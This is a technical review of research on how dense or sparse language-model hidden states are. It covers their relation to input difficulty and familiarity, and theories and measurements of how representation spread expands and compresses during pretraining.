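Difficulty accounts for 1.7% of the variance in Top-10% energy in the 3B model (a correlation of 0.13) and 7.3% in the 1.5B model (0.27). If both quantities roughly follow a bell curve, the harder of two randomly chosen problems has the sparser hidden state about 54% of the time in the 3B model and 59% in the 1.5B model. All three signs reverse at layer 8, so the pattern does not hold at every layer.

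The gap between 0.9 and 0.13 looks like a contradiction, but averaging can produce it. Suppose that a problem's sparsity depends linearly on its difficulty level, plus variation that has nothing to do with the level. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance that comes from the level and $\sigma^2$ the remaining variance. The correlation across single problems is then

$$r = \frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}}.$$

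Averaging $n$ problems at each level divides the unrelated variance by $n$ and leaves $\tau^2$ as it was, so the correlation across level averages is about

$$R = \frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}}.$$

MATH-500 has 100 problems per level on average. With $n = 100$, a correlation of 0.13 across single problems becomes 0.80 across level averages, and 0.27 becomes 0.94. Working backwards, a value of 0.915 requires a correlation of only about 0.22 across single problems. With enough problems per level, $R$ approaches 1 however small $r$ is. (Jin and colleagues correlated sparsity with accuracy and not with the level itself, but this makes little difference if accuracy falls steadily from level to level.)

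Both kinds of correlation are legitimate. The level averages suggest that hidden states are sparser on average for harder problems, as the claim about familiarity predicts. But the density of a single hidden state is a poor predictor of how hard that problem is.

Jin and colleagues use sparsity on a single problem to estimate its difficulty, then choose worked examples for the prompt that are about as hard as the question. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B solved 76.6% of MATH-500, compared with 75.2% using Auto-CoT, an existing method. The difference is seven problems out of 500, which is small enough to be chance.

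### Which models were instruction-tuned

The Qwen and Llama models in Jin and colleagues' experiments were most likely all instruction-tuned. The paper names two of them in full, as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Elsewhere it drops the "Instruct" suffix, even for the 3B model in the experiment with added answer options, so a name without the suffix does not indicate a base model. The prompts also follow a chat-model format, with a system message telling the model that it is a helpful assistant. Jin and colleagues also contrast their own small models with "instruction-tuned modern LLMs" when introducing them.

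Fine-tuning could therefore have produced the pattern. Jin and colleagues' evidence that the pattern appears before fine-tuning comes instead from small transformers that they pretrained only on invented facts.

### From hard to unfamiliar

In their abstract, Jin and colleagues define difficulty as the degree of "out-of-distribution" shift, meaning how far an input lies from the training data. The first version of the paper framed the finding as one about distribution shift, while the revised version focuses more on difficulty. None of the four experiments measures how often the prompts, or anything like them, appeared in training. Familiarity is therefore an interpretation of the results, and each experiment also varies something else.

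| What makes the prompt harder | What else changes |
|---|---|
| Harder mathematics | Topic, notation and probably length |
| More answer options | Length, and the number of letters the model can answer with |
| A false passage | Agreement between the passage and what the model learned in training |
| Longer background text | Length, and the amount of irrelevant material |

Harder mathematics problems may well be less familiar on average, but someone would have to check this against the training data, since a famous competition problem may appear on hundreds of web pages.

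Adding answer options affects the prediction directly. Jin and colleagues instruct the model to reply with only a letter, so the model must compute a probability for each letter from the last hidden state. A model that guesses evenly has 3.3 bits of uncertainty with 10 options and 4.3 bits with 20. The hidden state could become sparser because the model is less certain of the letter, even if the question is no less familiar. The same explanation could apply to false passages, which contain ordinary words but support a different answer from the one the model learned in training.

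Uncertainty about the next token is a less convincing explanation for the mathematics results. The mathematics prompt includes an instruction to put the final answer at the end of the reply, so the next token is probably the first word of a worked solution. A model can assign that word a high probability and still get the answer wrong.

The random-word result is the best evidence here for the familiarity explanation. The prompt that starts with one stray word is shorter than the others in its group but has the sparsest hidden state, so length cannot explain the result if longer prompts are supposed to give sparser states. The question about mangoes is also no harder than before, but the text as a whole looks odd. An unusual format may therefore be enough to make the last hidden state sparser, though this result comes from one model, and the topic was equally familiar in every prompt.

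### Famous and obscure names

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tests four instruction-tuned models from the Polish Bielik family, with 1.5 to 11 billion weights, keeping the wording of the prompt fixed and changing only the name. For athletes, the prompt is the Polish for "Who is [name]? Answer in one sentence." The test uses the names of 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure but real ones and 42 that Brzezinka invented. The sets for cities, writers and musicians are the same size.

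Brzezinka measured activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had produced any of its answer. The measurements come from inside each layer's feed-forward network, which expands the hidden state into a longer list of neuron activations before writing its result back. With $p_i$ for neuron $i$'s share of the squared activation, the two statistics are

$$\text{IPR} = \sum_i p_i^2, \qquad S = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

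IPR (inverse participation ratio) is higher when fewer neurons hold most of the activation. For the vector (3, 1, 1, 1), it is 0.58. $S$ is the same entropy used in per-vector effective rank, so it is higher for denser vectors. Before computing either measure, Brzezinka capped the largest 1% of activations so that a few extreme neurons could not dominate the result.

The study uses AUROC to score how well each statistic separates two groups of names. AUROC is the probability that a random member of one group ranks above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Each activation figure below comes from the better of the two statistics at the best layer.

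| Model | Famous vs obscure | Obscure vs invented | Famous vs obscure, by number of tokens in the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 1.5B | 0.989 | 0.699 | 0.694 |
| Bielik 4.5B | 0.994 | 0.741 | 0.694 |
| Bielik 7B | 1.000 | 0.824 | 0.518 |
| Bielik 11B | 0.971 | 0.806 | 0.518 |

Comparing famous with obscure athletes controls for odd-looking names. An invented name might produce unusual activations simply because it is a strange string of letters, but both groups here have real Polish names. Token count barely separates the groups in the 7B and 11B models, while activations separate them with scores of 1.000 and 0.971. Odd strings do have some effect, since activations also separate obscure names from invented ones with scores of 0.70 to 0.82, even though the two should be about equally unfamiliar. But this effect is too small to explain the main result.

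Choosing the best layer after seeing the data inflates these scores. To find out by how much, Brzezinka shuffled the labels for famous and invented athletes thousands of times and chose the best layer again each time. The score exceeded about 0.71 in only 5% of shuffles. Using half the names to choose the layer and the other half to test it still gave average scores of 0.93 to 0.97. The cap on extreme activations matters more for individual layers than for the best-layer score. In the 1.5B model, removing the cap lowered the best-layer score for entropy from 0.944 to 0.905, but the score at the layer that had been best fell to 0.731.

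The Bielik results also suggest that these statistics reflect whether a name is familiar more than whether the model can answer questions about that person. Brzezinka had each model answer every question five times and used another language model to judge the answers. Under a strict standard, the 1.5B model got all five answers right for none of the 42 famous athletes, and the 11B model for 19. (A more lenient standard raised these numbers to 6 and 33.) In both models, the activations separated famous from obscure names almost perfectly, but they were much worse at separating the famous athletes the model described correctly from those it got wrong. The scores for this second task were 0.68 to 0.78 in the comparisons with enough athletes on both sides, which is close to what choosing the best layer can produce by chance.

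Results from two of Google's Gemma 4 models give some further support. Averaged over the four subjects, the score for famous against obscure names was 0.90 in the smaller model and 0.95 in the larger. In the comparison with invented names, scores were lowest for athletes and musicians, many of whom are well known mainly in Poland, as expected if the activations depend on how familiar a name is to the particular model. However, Brzezinka used fame as a stand-in for how often a name appears in the training data and did not count the appearances.

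The published scores do not confirm Jin and colleagues' claim, because they do not show whether famous or unfamiliar names give denser activations. Brzezinka reports the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, so a score of 0.97 could mean that famous names nearly always give denser activations or nearly always give sparser ones. Brzezinka expected memory retrieval to be concentrated in a few neurons and recommends treating widely spread activation as a sign that a name is unfamiliar, whereas Jin and colleagues treat it as a sign of familiarity.

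Both could be right, because they measure different vectors. Each neuron in the feed-forward network adds its own fixed vector to the hidden state, multiplied by the neuron's activation. If only one neuron is active, the activations are as sparse as possible, but the vector it adds can have large values in every coordinate. A familiar name could therefore produce sparse activations inside the feed-forward network and a dense hidden state after it. The Bielik study is good evidence that familiarity affects how activation is distributed, but it does not establish whether familiarity makes the last hidden state denser or sparser.

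### Density of computation

Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* that models need less computation to predict common tokens, which might also seem to contradict Jin and colleagues. They tested ten models with 7 to 14 billion weights on about 5,000 short Wikipedia passages.

Kervadec and colleagues broke a model's processing of a prompt into individual additions, such as the vector that one attention head carries from one token to another. A 100-token prompt in a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer involves about 5 million of them. Starting from the last hidden state and working backwards, they repeatedly selected the addition that made the largest relative contribution to the vector it fed into. They then ran the model with only the selected additions and measured how far its predicted probabilities were from the full model's. About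 0.1% of the additions was typically enough to recover the most likely next token, but recovering the rest of the distribution took far more.

They repeated this for 26 selection sizes and took the area under the error curve as the *computation density* of the input. Density is low if a small selection reproduces the full prediction, and high if the error persists until most of the additions are restored. Across the ten models, density correlated negatively with the frequency of the most likely next token (−0.45 to −0.22) and positively, but more weakly, with the uncertainty of the prediction (0.04 to 0.37).

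Computation density is the number of operations a prediction needs, while the density of a hidden state depends on how activation is spread over its coordinates. One can be high while the other is low. For example, if a single addition writes the vector (1, 1, 1, 1), the computation is sparse but the result is fully dense. If four additions write (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1), they sum to (4, 0, 0, 0), which is as sparse as a nonzero vector can be, even though producing it took all four additions.

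*At the Edge of Understanding* found that unusual inputs, including prompts with small typos, activate more concepts inside a model. It identifies concepts with a sparse autoencoder, which describes a hidden state as a sum of learned directions. The same example applies here. A sum of more directions can still be concentrated in fewer coordinates, so this result does not contradict Jin and colleagues' either.

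Kervadec and colleagues also define frequency differently, as how common the *predicted* token is rather than how familiar the input is. An unfamiliar input can have a common next token, as when a passage about an obscure village continues with "the". Still, their results suggest that comparisons of familiar and unfamiliar prompts should match the predicted token's frequency and the model's uncertainty, since both are related to how the model processes its input. Nearly all of their models are base models, so these relationships do not depend on instruction tuning.

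## Theories of why representations concentrate and then spread

Jin and colleagues pretrained a small transformer from scratch on a synthetic knowledge graph, a set of invented facts about numbered entities. During training, the Top-5% energy of its last hidden states rose from about 28% to about 32% and then fell back to about 28%. They offer a mathematical model to explain this change in density. Li and colleagues offer another model to explain why the hidden states of many inputs first spread over more directions and later concentrate in a few. Both models replace the transformer with something much simpler.

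### Weight decay against the gradient

Jin and colleagues start with $n$ training examples. Example $i$ produces a hidden state $h_i$, and the readout turns it into logits. The loss is cross-entropy, the usual one in pretraining, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token $y_i$. Its gradient with respect to the hidden state is

$$g_i = \sum_v p_{i,v}\, w_v - w_{y_i}.$$

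Training moves the hidden state against this gradient, towards the readout row of the correct token and away from the probability-weighted average of all the rows. The gradient shrinks as the prediction improves and reaches zero when the correct token's probability is 1.

Training adjusts weights, however, and a step on one example can also move the hidden states of others. The model describes this with a number $K_{ik}$, the strength with which a step on example $k$ moves hidden state $i$. Many training recipes also include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Here it pulls each hidden state towards zero with strength $\lambda$. With a dot for the rate of change, the equation of motion is

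$$\dot h_i = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^n K_{ik}\, g_k - \lambda h_i + r_i,$$

where $r_i$ collects everything else that moves the hidden state. The equation is exact, with $r_i = 0$, if the hidden state is a trained matrix multiplied by fixed features of the input. For a transformer it is an assumption.

The theorem concerns the mean absolute value of the coordinates, averaged over all examples, written $N$ here. The absolute value of a coordinate grows when the coordinate moves away from zero and falls when it moves towards zero, so

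$$\dot N = P - \lambda N + R, \qquad P = -\frac{1}{n^2 d}\sum_{i,k} K_{ik}\,\operatorname{sign}(h_i)\cdot g_k.$$

$P$ is the push from the gradient, $\lambda N$ is the contraction from weight decay and $R$ is the contribution of the $r_i$. (The proof uses a smoothed absolute value, because the ordinary one has no derivative at zero.)

Early in training, the readout is weak. If $M$ is the most that the readout can stretch a vector and $\kappa$ is the largest of the $K_{ik}$ in absolute value, the push cannot exceed $B = \sqrt{2}\,\kappa M/\sqrt{d}$. Leaving out $R$, this gives $\dot N \le B - \lambda N$, and therefore

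$$N(t) \le N(0)\,e^{-\lambda t} + \frac{B}{\lambda}\big(1 - e^{-\lambda t}\big).$$

$N$ must fall for as long as it is above $B/\lambda$, which is a low level when $M$ is small.

The second half of the theorem guarantees growth during some later window. Its main conditions, which must hold throughout the window, are:

- A fixed share of the examples stays hard, so the model keeps giving wrong tokens at least some minimum probability.
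- On each hard example, one wrong token clearly outscores the other wrong ones, and moving the hidden state away from that token's row and towards the correct one enlarges its existing coordinates on balance.
- Steps on other examples barely move the hidden states of the hard ones.
- The model predicts all the remaining examples almost perfectly, and steps on the hard examples barely move their hidden states.
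- $N$ starts far enough below a ceiling $N^*$, the level at which weight decay could cancel the push.

Under these conditions $\dot N \ge \lambda(N^* - N)$, which is positive throughout the window.

A case with one example, one coordinate and two tokens illustrates both halves. Let $v$ be the readout value of the correct token minus that of the wrong one, and set $K = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. The probability of the wrong token is $q = 1/(1+e^{vh})$, and the equation of motion becomes $\dot h = qv - 0.1h$.

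| Moment | $v$ | $h$ | $q$ | Push $qv$ | Decay $0.1h$ | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.100 | −0.095 |
| 20 time units later | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.018 | −0.013 |
| Readout has grown | 1 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.455 | 0.018 | +0.437 |
| Final balance | 1 | 1.63 | 0.16 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0 |

At first the readout hardly distinguishes the two tokens, so the prediction error pushes only weakly on the hidden state, and weight decay shrinks it. Once the readout has grown, the same kind of error pushes almost 100 times harder, and the hidden state grows until the prediction is good enough for this push and weight decay to balance.

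### Where the theorem and the experiment differ

In the table, $v$ jumps from 0.01 to 1 by assumption, and the theorem does not prove this step. Jin and colleagues describe a proven two-phase trajectory in their introduction, but they note after the proof that the theorem "does not claim that a single continuous interval exhibits a full U-shape". The theorem guarantees an early fall under one set of conditions and later growth under another, but it does not show that training leads from the first set of conditions to the second.

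Jin and colleagues also trained their transformers without weight decay, which drives the early fall in the theorem. With $\lambda = 0$, the threshold $B/\lambda$ is infinite, so the first half of the theorem guarantees nothing, though the growth argument still works. A hidden state can still shrink for reasons other than the one in the theorem. In the one-coordinate case with $\lambda = 0$ and $v = 1$, for example, a hidden state that starts at −1 passes through zero on its way to positive values, so its absolute value falls and then rises.

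A more serious problem is that the theorem concerns size, while the published training curves show Top-k energy and effective rank, which don't depend on scale. Weight decay multiplies every coordinate by the same factor, so it can shrink a representation without making it any more concentrated. Shrinking (3, 1) to (1.5, 0.5) halves the mean absolute value, but the larger coordinate still holds 90% of the energy. The later growth in size can make the representation either more or less dense. Adding 1 to both coordinates of (1.5, 0.5) gives (2.5, 1.5), and adding 2 to the first gives (3.5, 0.5). Both changes raise the mean absolute value from 1 to 2, but the larger coordinate's share of the energy falls to 74% in the first case and rises to 98% in the second.

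In the setting where the equation of motion is exact, if the starting weights are independent Gaussian numbers, the expected Top-5% energy of a hidden state stays at the Gaussian value of about 28% throughout training. Jin and colleagues do not discuss this consequence. Rotating the hidden states and the readout rows together rotates the gradients with them, and weight decay treats all directions alike, so training does not favor any direction because of where the axes lie. The starting weights do not favor any direction either, so the hidden state for a given input is equally likely to point in any direction at every moment of training.

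The measured rise of about four points is too large to be chance, so it must come from something that this setting leaves out. Two features of real training treat coordinates separately. The normalisation steps apply a learned gain to each coordinate, and AdamW, the default optimiser in the Hugging Face training software that Jin and colleagues used, sets a separate step size for every weight. Either could make some coordinates larger than others, and neither appears in the theory.

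The theory also omits the final normalisation. In the theory's model, a longer hidden state makes the prediction more confident, which is why the gradient can lengthen the state. In the LLaMA design that Jin and colleagues used for their transformers, normalisation rescales the last hidden state before the readout, so lengthening it does not change the prediction.

### Hard examples or mastered ones

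Jin and colleagues attribute the late fall in Top-k energy to mastery, meaning that a model's hidden states for a pattern become denser the more often it has trained on that pattern. In the theorem, however, the growth comes from examples that the model keeps getting wrong. For a mastered example, the gradient is close to zero, and if other examples have little influence on it, the equation of motion reduces to $\dot h_i \approx -\lambda h_i$, so the hidden state shrinks. The proof limits the interference that well-predicted examples can cause. $N$ is an average over the whole training set, so the proof does not compare familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones.

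Extending the one-coordinate case brings it closer to the verbal account. Suppose a rarer example receives a tenth of the gradient push, because it appears a tenth as often, while weight decay acts on it at full strength. Its hidden state settles at 0.40 instead of 1.63, and the correct token's probability is 0.60 instead of 0.84. Greater exposure now leads to a larger hidden state, but still not to a denser one. Real models show some evidence of such an imbalance. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Pinto and colleagues, who found that weight decay weakens rare tokens disproportionately and that the average training loss does not reveal this. This mechanism also depends on weight decay, so it cannot explain the synthetic experiment.

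The conditions for the later growth are also very strict. Let $n$ be the number of examples, $\rho$ the share that are hard, and $\bar\alpha$ the upper limit on the probability of error for each of the others. The theorem requires $\bar\alpha < (\rho/n)^2$ so that the push from the hard examples outweighs the allowance for the rest. With 10,000 examples, a fifth of them hard, the model would have to predict each of the other 8,000 with an error probability below 4 in 10 billion.

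Much of this strictness comes from a loose step in the proof, which allows the easy examples to influence one another at full strength, while each hard example's effect on itself has a weight of only $1/n$. A tighter argument could relax the condition. The synthetic transformer's accuracy levelled off at 75–80%, so it plausibly had a persistent group of hard examples, but the theorem as stated probably does not apply to that run.

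### Directions that grow at different rates

Li and colleagues also study cross-entropy and gradient descent, but without weight decay. They stack the hidden states of the examples as the rows of a matrix $F$ and write the readout vectors as the columns of a matrix $W$, so that $FW$ contains the logits. A third matrix $A$ contains the errors. Its entry for an example and a token is the predicted probability, minus 1 if the token is the correct one. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

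$$\dot F = -\eta A W^\top, \qquad \dot W = -\eta F^\top A.$$

Li and colleagues' analysis assumes that the hidden state is a linear function of the input and that the input vectors are perpendicular, so learning one example does not directly change the hidden state of another. They call the second assumption unrealistic and present it as a first step.

Any matrix of hidden states can be written as a sum of perpendicular directions, each with a strength $\sigma_i$, called a singular value. Apart from the subtraction of the average, $\sigma_i^2$ is proportional to the variance along direction $i$, so these strengths determine RankMe. The two equations above imply that $F^\top F$ and $WW^\top$ change at the same rate. If they are equal at the start, they stay equal, and the hidden states and the readout always share the same directions with the same strengths. Each strength then obeys

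$$\dot\sigma_i = s_i\,\sigma_i, \qquad s_i = -\eta\, u_i^\top A z_i,$$

where $u_i$ records how much each example uses the direction and $z_i$ how much each token does. The rate $s_i$ is large when strengthening the direction would correct many of the errors that the model still makes.

Token frequency affects growth through $A$. An untrained model with a large vocabulary gives every token a probability near zero, so $A$ is close to −1 at the correct tokens and close to 0 elsewhere. As a result, a direction that involves only the examples of one token, which occurs $m$ times, grows at the rate $\eta\sqrt{m}$. If one token occurs 16 times and another 4 times, the first token's direction grows at twice the rate of the second's, so when the first has grown 100-fold, the second has grown only 10-fold. Li and colleagues prove a looser result, an upper limit on the growth rates that increases with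 the count of the most frequent token. They call the early advantage of frequent tokens *primacy bias*, and the tendency of strong directions to grow fastest *selection bias*.

Selection bias by itself does not concentrate the variance. If two directions have strengths 2 and 1 and both grow by half, to 3 and 1.5, the stronger one gains twice as much, but RankMe stays at 1.65. The change in RankMe depends on the difference between the rates $s_1$ and $s_2$. If the weaker direction grows faster for a while and the strengths reach 2.5 and 2, RankMe rises to 1.95. If the stronger one then grows faster and the strengths reach 5 and 2.5, RankMe returns to 1.65. Both directions grow throughout, so "compression" here means that the stronger direction grows faster, without the weaker one shrinking.

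The equations do not determine when $s_1$ overtakes $s_2$, so Li and colleagues rely on a small simulation for the order of events. In the simulation, the frequent tokens separate first, and the directions of the hidden states and the readout line up. The hidden states then expand, predictions for frequent tokens become more confident, and RankMe rises. Finally, the rare tokens start to separate. There are fewer dimensions than tokens, so the rare tokens have to reuse directions that the frequent ones already occupy, and more of the new information goes into the dominant direction. After about 200 steps, the dominant direction grows in strength faster than the other, and RankMe falls.

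Four control simulations change the loss, the token frequencies or the number of dimensions:

| Simulation | What follows the initial alignment |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, unequal frequencies, too few dimensions | Expansion, then compression |
| Cross-entropy, two examples of every token | Expansion only |
| Cross-entropy, three dimensions for four tokens | Expansion only |
| Squared error, equal frequencies | Fast expansion that levels off |
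| Squared error, unequal frequencies | The same, and the model learns only the most frequent tokens |

The third simulation is meant to remove the bottleneck, and it probably does, even though it has only three dimensions for four tokens. This is because four points can all be equally far apart in three dimensions, as the corners of a tetrahedron. Also, adding the same constant to all the logits doesn't change the softmax's output, so separating $|V|$ tokens freely takes only $|V| - 1$ dimensions.

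The result with squared error may arise because this loss gives each logit a fixed target, so growth stops once the model reaches it. Under cross-entropy, the correct token's probability never quite reaches 1, so the remaining error keeps driving growth.

Li and colleagues describe unequal frequencies and a bottleneck as necessary for compression. Their controls support this for their simulation but do not prove it for transformers. The growth law also depends on $F^\top F$ equaling $WW^\top$. AdamW, which was used to train Pythia and OLMo 2, breaks this equality because it uses a separate step size for each parameter.

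### Twenty symbols in 2,048 dimensions

Jin and colleagues expect representations to become denser late in training, while Li and colleagues expect them to compress. Both can be right, because density and spread can change independently. But the synthetic experiment differs from ordinary pretraining in the condition that Li and colleagues found decisive.

The synthetic models of Jin and colleagues have no bottleneck, because even the smallest has 512 dimensions for a vocabulary of about 20 symbols. The symbols are the letters P and Q, the ten digits, a few punctuation and spacing characters, and four control symbols. Each model's width is 64 times its number of attention heads, so the largest has 2,048 dimensions, or about 100 per symbol. Pythia-1B has the same width but 50,304 readout rows, or about 25 tokens per dimension.

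The bottleneck prevents a real model from assigning arbitrary probabilities to the whole vocabulary in every context. As *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) explains, the model's table of logits has a rank of at most $d$, however many contexts it covers. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) examines this limit, which is 2,560 for a model with 2.8 billion weights, as a possible reason why predictions deviate from the next-token frequencies in the training data. The limit has no effect in the synthetic transformers, because their table of logits has only 20 columns and so cannot have a rank above 20.

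A model can still find the most likely token despite this limit, because two dimensions are enough for that. If the readout rows lie around a circle, a hidden state that points at one row gives that row's token the highest logit, and lengthening the hidden state brings the token's probability as close to 1 as desired. *Lost in Backpropagation* therefore argues that capacity alone cannot fully explain the effect of the bottleneck, and that researchers should also study how the bottleneck changes training. Li and colleagues try to do this with their model.

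In the synthetic transformers, rare symbols do not compete with frequent ones for directions, so the late compression would not occur if the linear model applies to them. In a real model, this competition begins as the rare tokens separate, and neither theory predicts how it affects the density of individual hidden states. The hidden states might still become denser, or the dominant directions might align with a few coordinates and make them sparser. The late fall in Top-k energy is therefore weak evidence about the late pretraining of real models, in which Li and colleagues did measure compression.

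A modified experiment could settle whether this matters by giving every entity its own token, rather than spelling it out in digits, and using enough entities for the vocabulary to exceed 2,048. The entities' frequencies should also be unequal, since the linear model needs both a bottleneck and unequal frequencies for compression. If Top-k energy still rose and then fell, the absence of a bottleneck would not be the explanation.

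### When there is room for every label

A newer theory covers the case without a bottleneck. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, trained small transformers on artificial languages in which inputs share attributes but the labels do not show this. In the simplest language, each input consists of an arbitrary ID number, a shade such as "dark red" and a shape such as "small circle", and the label for this example is "red circle". Two colours and four shapes give eight labels, and in the loss, "red circle" is no more similar to "red square" than to "blue star".

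The hidden states nevertheless reflected the shared attributes early on. After 30 passes through the 800 examples, the hidden states for two kinds of red object were more similar than those for objects that differed in both colour and shape. By 10,000 passes this structure had weakened, and the distances between the eight groups had become more equal. Both stages were clearest in the largest models, so the early structure does not come from the models being too small.

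The two arrangements differ in spread. If similarity depends only on the number of shared attributes, the hidden states vary along four directions, one for colour and three for shape, with variances in the ratio 2:1:1:1 and a RankMe of 3.8. Eight equally distant groups vary equally along seven directions, so their RankMe is 7. Zhao and colleagues do not report RankMe, but their idealised patterns imply a late expansion with no compression after it, which agrees with the control with four tokens and three dimensions.

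To explain the sequence, Zhao and colleagues analyse a model with no attention and only one layer of learned vectors. It adds up the vectors of the input tokens, rescales the sum to length 1 and applies a readout. Inputs that contain "dark red" share that token's vector, so a training step on one of them also moves the others. They prove that, from a suitable starting point, the first training step shifts the similarities towards the shared attributes, and that the groups are equally distant if training reaches a global minimum of the loss. Like the theorem from Jin and colleagues, the proof covers the start and end of training but not what happens in between, although here the experiments do show that. Without the rescaling, the hidden states stay arranged by attributes.

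Most language models cannot reach this end point, because 50,304 equally distant groups would need 50,303 dimensions. In the most complex of the three artificial languages, which had 16 labels, models with 8 or 16 dimensions kept more of the early structure than wider ones. The theory concerns only the similarities between hidden states, so it makes no prediction about Top-k energy. Zhao and colleagues also trained their models for thousands of passes over the same data. Language models usually train on most of their text only once, so their training might end long before the second stage even if they had enough dimensions.

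## How spread across inputs changes in public checkpoints

Public checkpoints of full-sized models show the expansion and compression that Li and colleagues try to explain with their small simulation. Early in pretraining, the hidden states of different texts collapse onto a few directions. Their RankMe then grows two- to threefold and later shrinks. Studies of intrinsic dimension also find a large early change, but their results differ for the rest of training.

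### Collapse, expansion and compression

Li and colleagues followed OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion. At each checkpoint, they computed RankMe from the last hidden states of 15,000 web texts. The training loss fell almost steadily, but RankMe changed direction at least twice.

RankMe first fell rapidly in what Li and colleagues call the "warmup" phase, while the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) was still rising to its maximum. It then doubled or tripled in the "entropy-seeking" phase, as the hidden states came to vary along many more directions. It fell again in the "compression-seeking" phase, as the leading directions accounted for a growing share of the variance.

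Late checkpoints are not always compressed. RankMe in OLMo 2 7B rose and fell again late in its run of about 4 trillion tokens. In a separate fine-tuning experiment, Li and colleagues also describe the RankMe of OLMo 2 1B as increasing with longer pretraining.

The three phases appeared in intermediate layers as well as the last one, and with other evaluation texts, which makes a measurement error unlikely. The evidence that the pattern is universal is weaker. The Pythia models all trained on the same text in the same order, so agreement between sizes is only weak evidence that the phases would appear with other datasets or random seeds.

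The model's early predictions may help explain the collapse. At step 1,000, OLMo 2 7B produces repetitive text that has little to do with the prompt. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports that several model families go through an early period when their predictions mostly follow how common each word is. At the peak of this effect, regressions dominated by word frequency accounted for 86% to 98% of the variation in the models' log-probabilities. A model can predict roughly the same word frequencies after every prompt using similar last hidden states, so their spread could be small. Neither study tests this link directly.

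The collapse may also be a general consequence of starting from random weights. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) compares training a 28-layer model on time series from random weights and from the weights of a pretrained language model. With random weights, the hidden states at first varied almost equally in every direction, and their effective rank then collapsed in nearly all layers. With pretrained weights, the hidden states were already compressed, and their average effective rank on time series fell only moderately, as the early and late layers lost rank while the middle layers gained it.

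### N-grams and quiz questions

Li and colleagues link the expansion to the model learning short word patterns. For each token of an answer in TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, they found the longest stretch of preceding text that also occurs in the pretraining data, and counted which tokens followed it there. These counts give a probability for the answer based only on the pretraining data. They then computed the rank correlation between these probabilities and the model's.

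They call the result "distributional memorisation", but it mostly concerns short patterns. About 72% of the matching stretches had at most four tokens, and 89% had at most five. A high correlation means that the model's predictions follow local statistics of the training text, not that the model can recite passages.

In Pythia models from 1 to 12 billion weights, the n-gram correlation rose during expansion, peaked towards its end, and then levelled off or fell slightly during compression. Accuracy on SciQ's multiple-choice science questions improved in both phases. TriviaQA accuracy rose suddenly around when the correlation levelled off, so most of its improvement came during compression.

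Li and colleagues conclude that models learn short-range statistics during expansion and longer-range dependencies during compression. The different results on SciQ and TriviaQA might have a simpler cause. SciQ offers four options, so partial knowledge raises the score immediately. TriviaQA requires the model to produce the answer, which may take several tokens. Suppose an answer has four tokens, and the model's chance of getting each one right rises during training from 30% to 60% to 90%. Its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 0.8% to 13% to 66%. Steady improvement on single tokens can therefore look like a sudden gain in knowledge, even if the way the model represents the question doesn't change.

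Across checkpoints, SciQ accuracy correlated negatively with RankMe, with coefficients between −0.64 and −0.89 in the five Pythia models and −0.62 in OLMo 2 1B. Both measures rose during the expansion, however, so the relation cannot have been negative throughout. Because the sign of the overall correlation depends on how many checkpoints come from each phase, these figures do not establish that compressed hidden states are better for answering questions.

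The published p-values, most of them below 0.001, imply about 20 checkpoints for each Pythia model. These p-values are valid only if the checkpoints are independent, but each checkpoint continues from the one before. Any quantity that drifts downwards over most of a training run will correlate negatively with accuracy, even if it is unrelated to question answering.

### The directions that matter for SciQ

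The models could answer SciQ questions without the leading directions, which suggests that compression does not improve accuracy by strengthening them. Li and colleagues found that OLMo 2 7B and Pythia-1B showed the same contrast between removing the leading directions and keeping only those.

| Directions kept in OLMo 2 7B | SciQ accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 0.970 |
| All except the top 10 | 0.966 |
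| All except the top 50 | 0.970 |
| Only the top 50 | 0.308 |
| Only the top 10 | 0.155 |

The ten leading directions alone scored below the 0.25 expected from random guessing, and the top 50 scored only slightly above it. The four other models in the test behaved similarly.

Compression therefore concentrates variance in directions that contribute little to performance on SciQ. RankMe can fall without the model discarding the information in its weaker directions. The ablation also makes it harder to attribute the gains in accuracy to the growth of the leading directions. The leading directions may matter more for other tasks, but Li and colleagues report the ablation only for SciQ.

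### Intrinsic dimension over training

*The Shape of Learning* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2023) had already reported an expansion followed by compression, using a different statistic. It estimated the intrinsic dimension of hidden states from Wikipedia text, using each point's two nearest neighbours, and averaged the estimates over all layers for checkpoints of Pythia-2.8B, TinyLlama and four models from the multilingual Bloom series. The average rose sharply early in training and declined later. The paper found no connection between the timing of this rise and fall and the length of the learning-rate warmup.

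Razzhigaev and colleagues also measured anisotropy, meaning how unevenly hidden states are spread over directions. Their measure is the share of variance along the single strongest direction:

$$\text{anisotropy} = \frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_i \lambda_i}.$$

Anisotropy, the share of variance in the strongest direction, grew during training and then stabilised, with the highest values in the middle layers. Anisotropy and RankMe can rise together. If two directions each hold half the variance, anisotropy is 0.5 and RankMe is 2. If one direction holds 60% and ten others hold 4% each, anisotropy is 0.6 and RankMe is 4.9. In the second case, the strongest direction holds a larger share, but the remaining variance is spread over many more directions.

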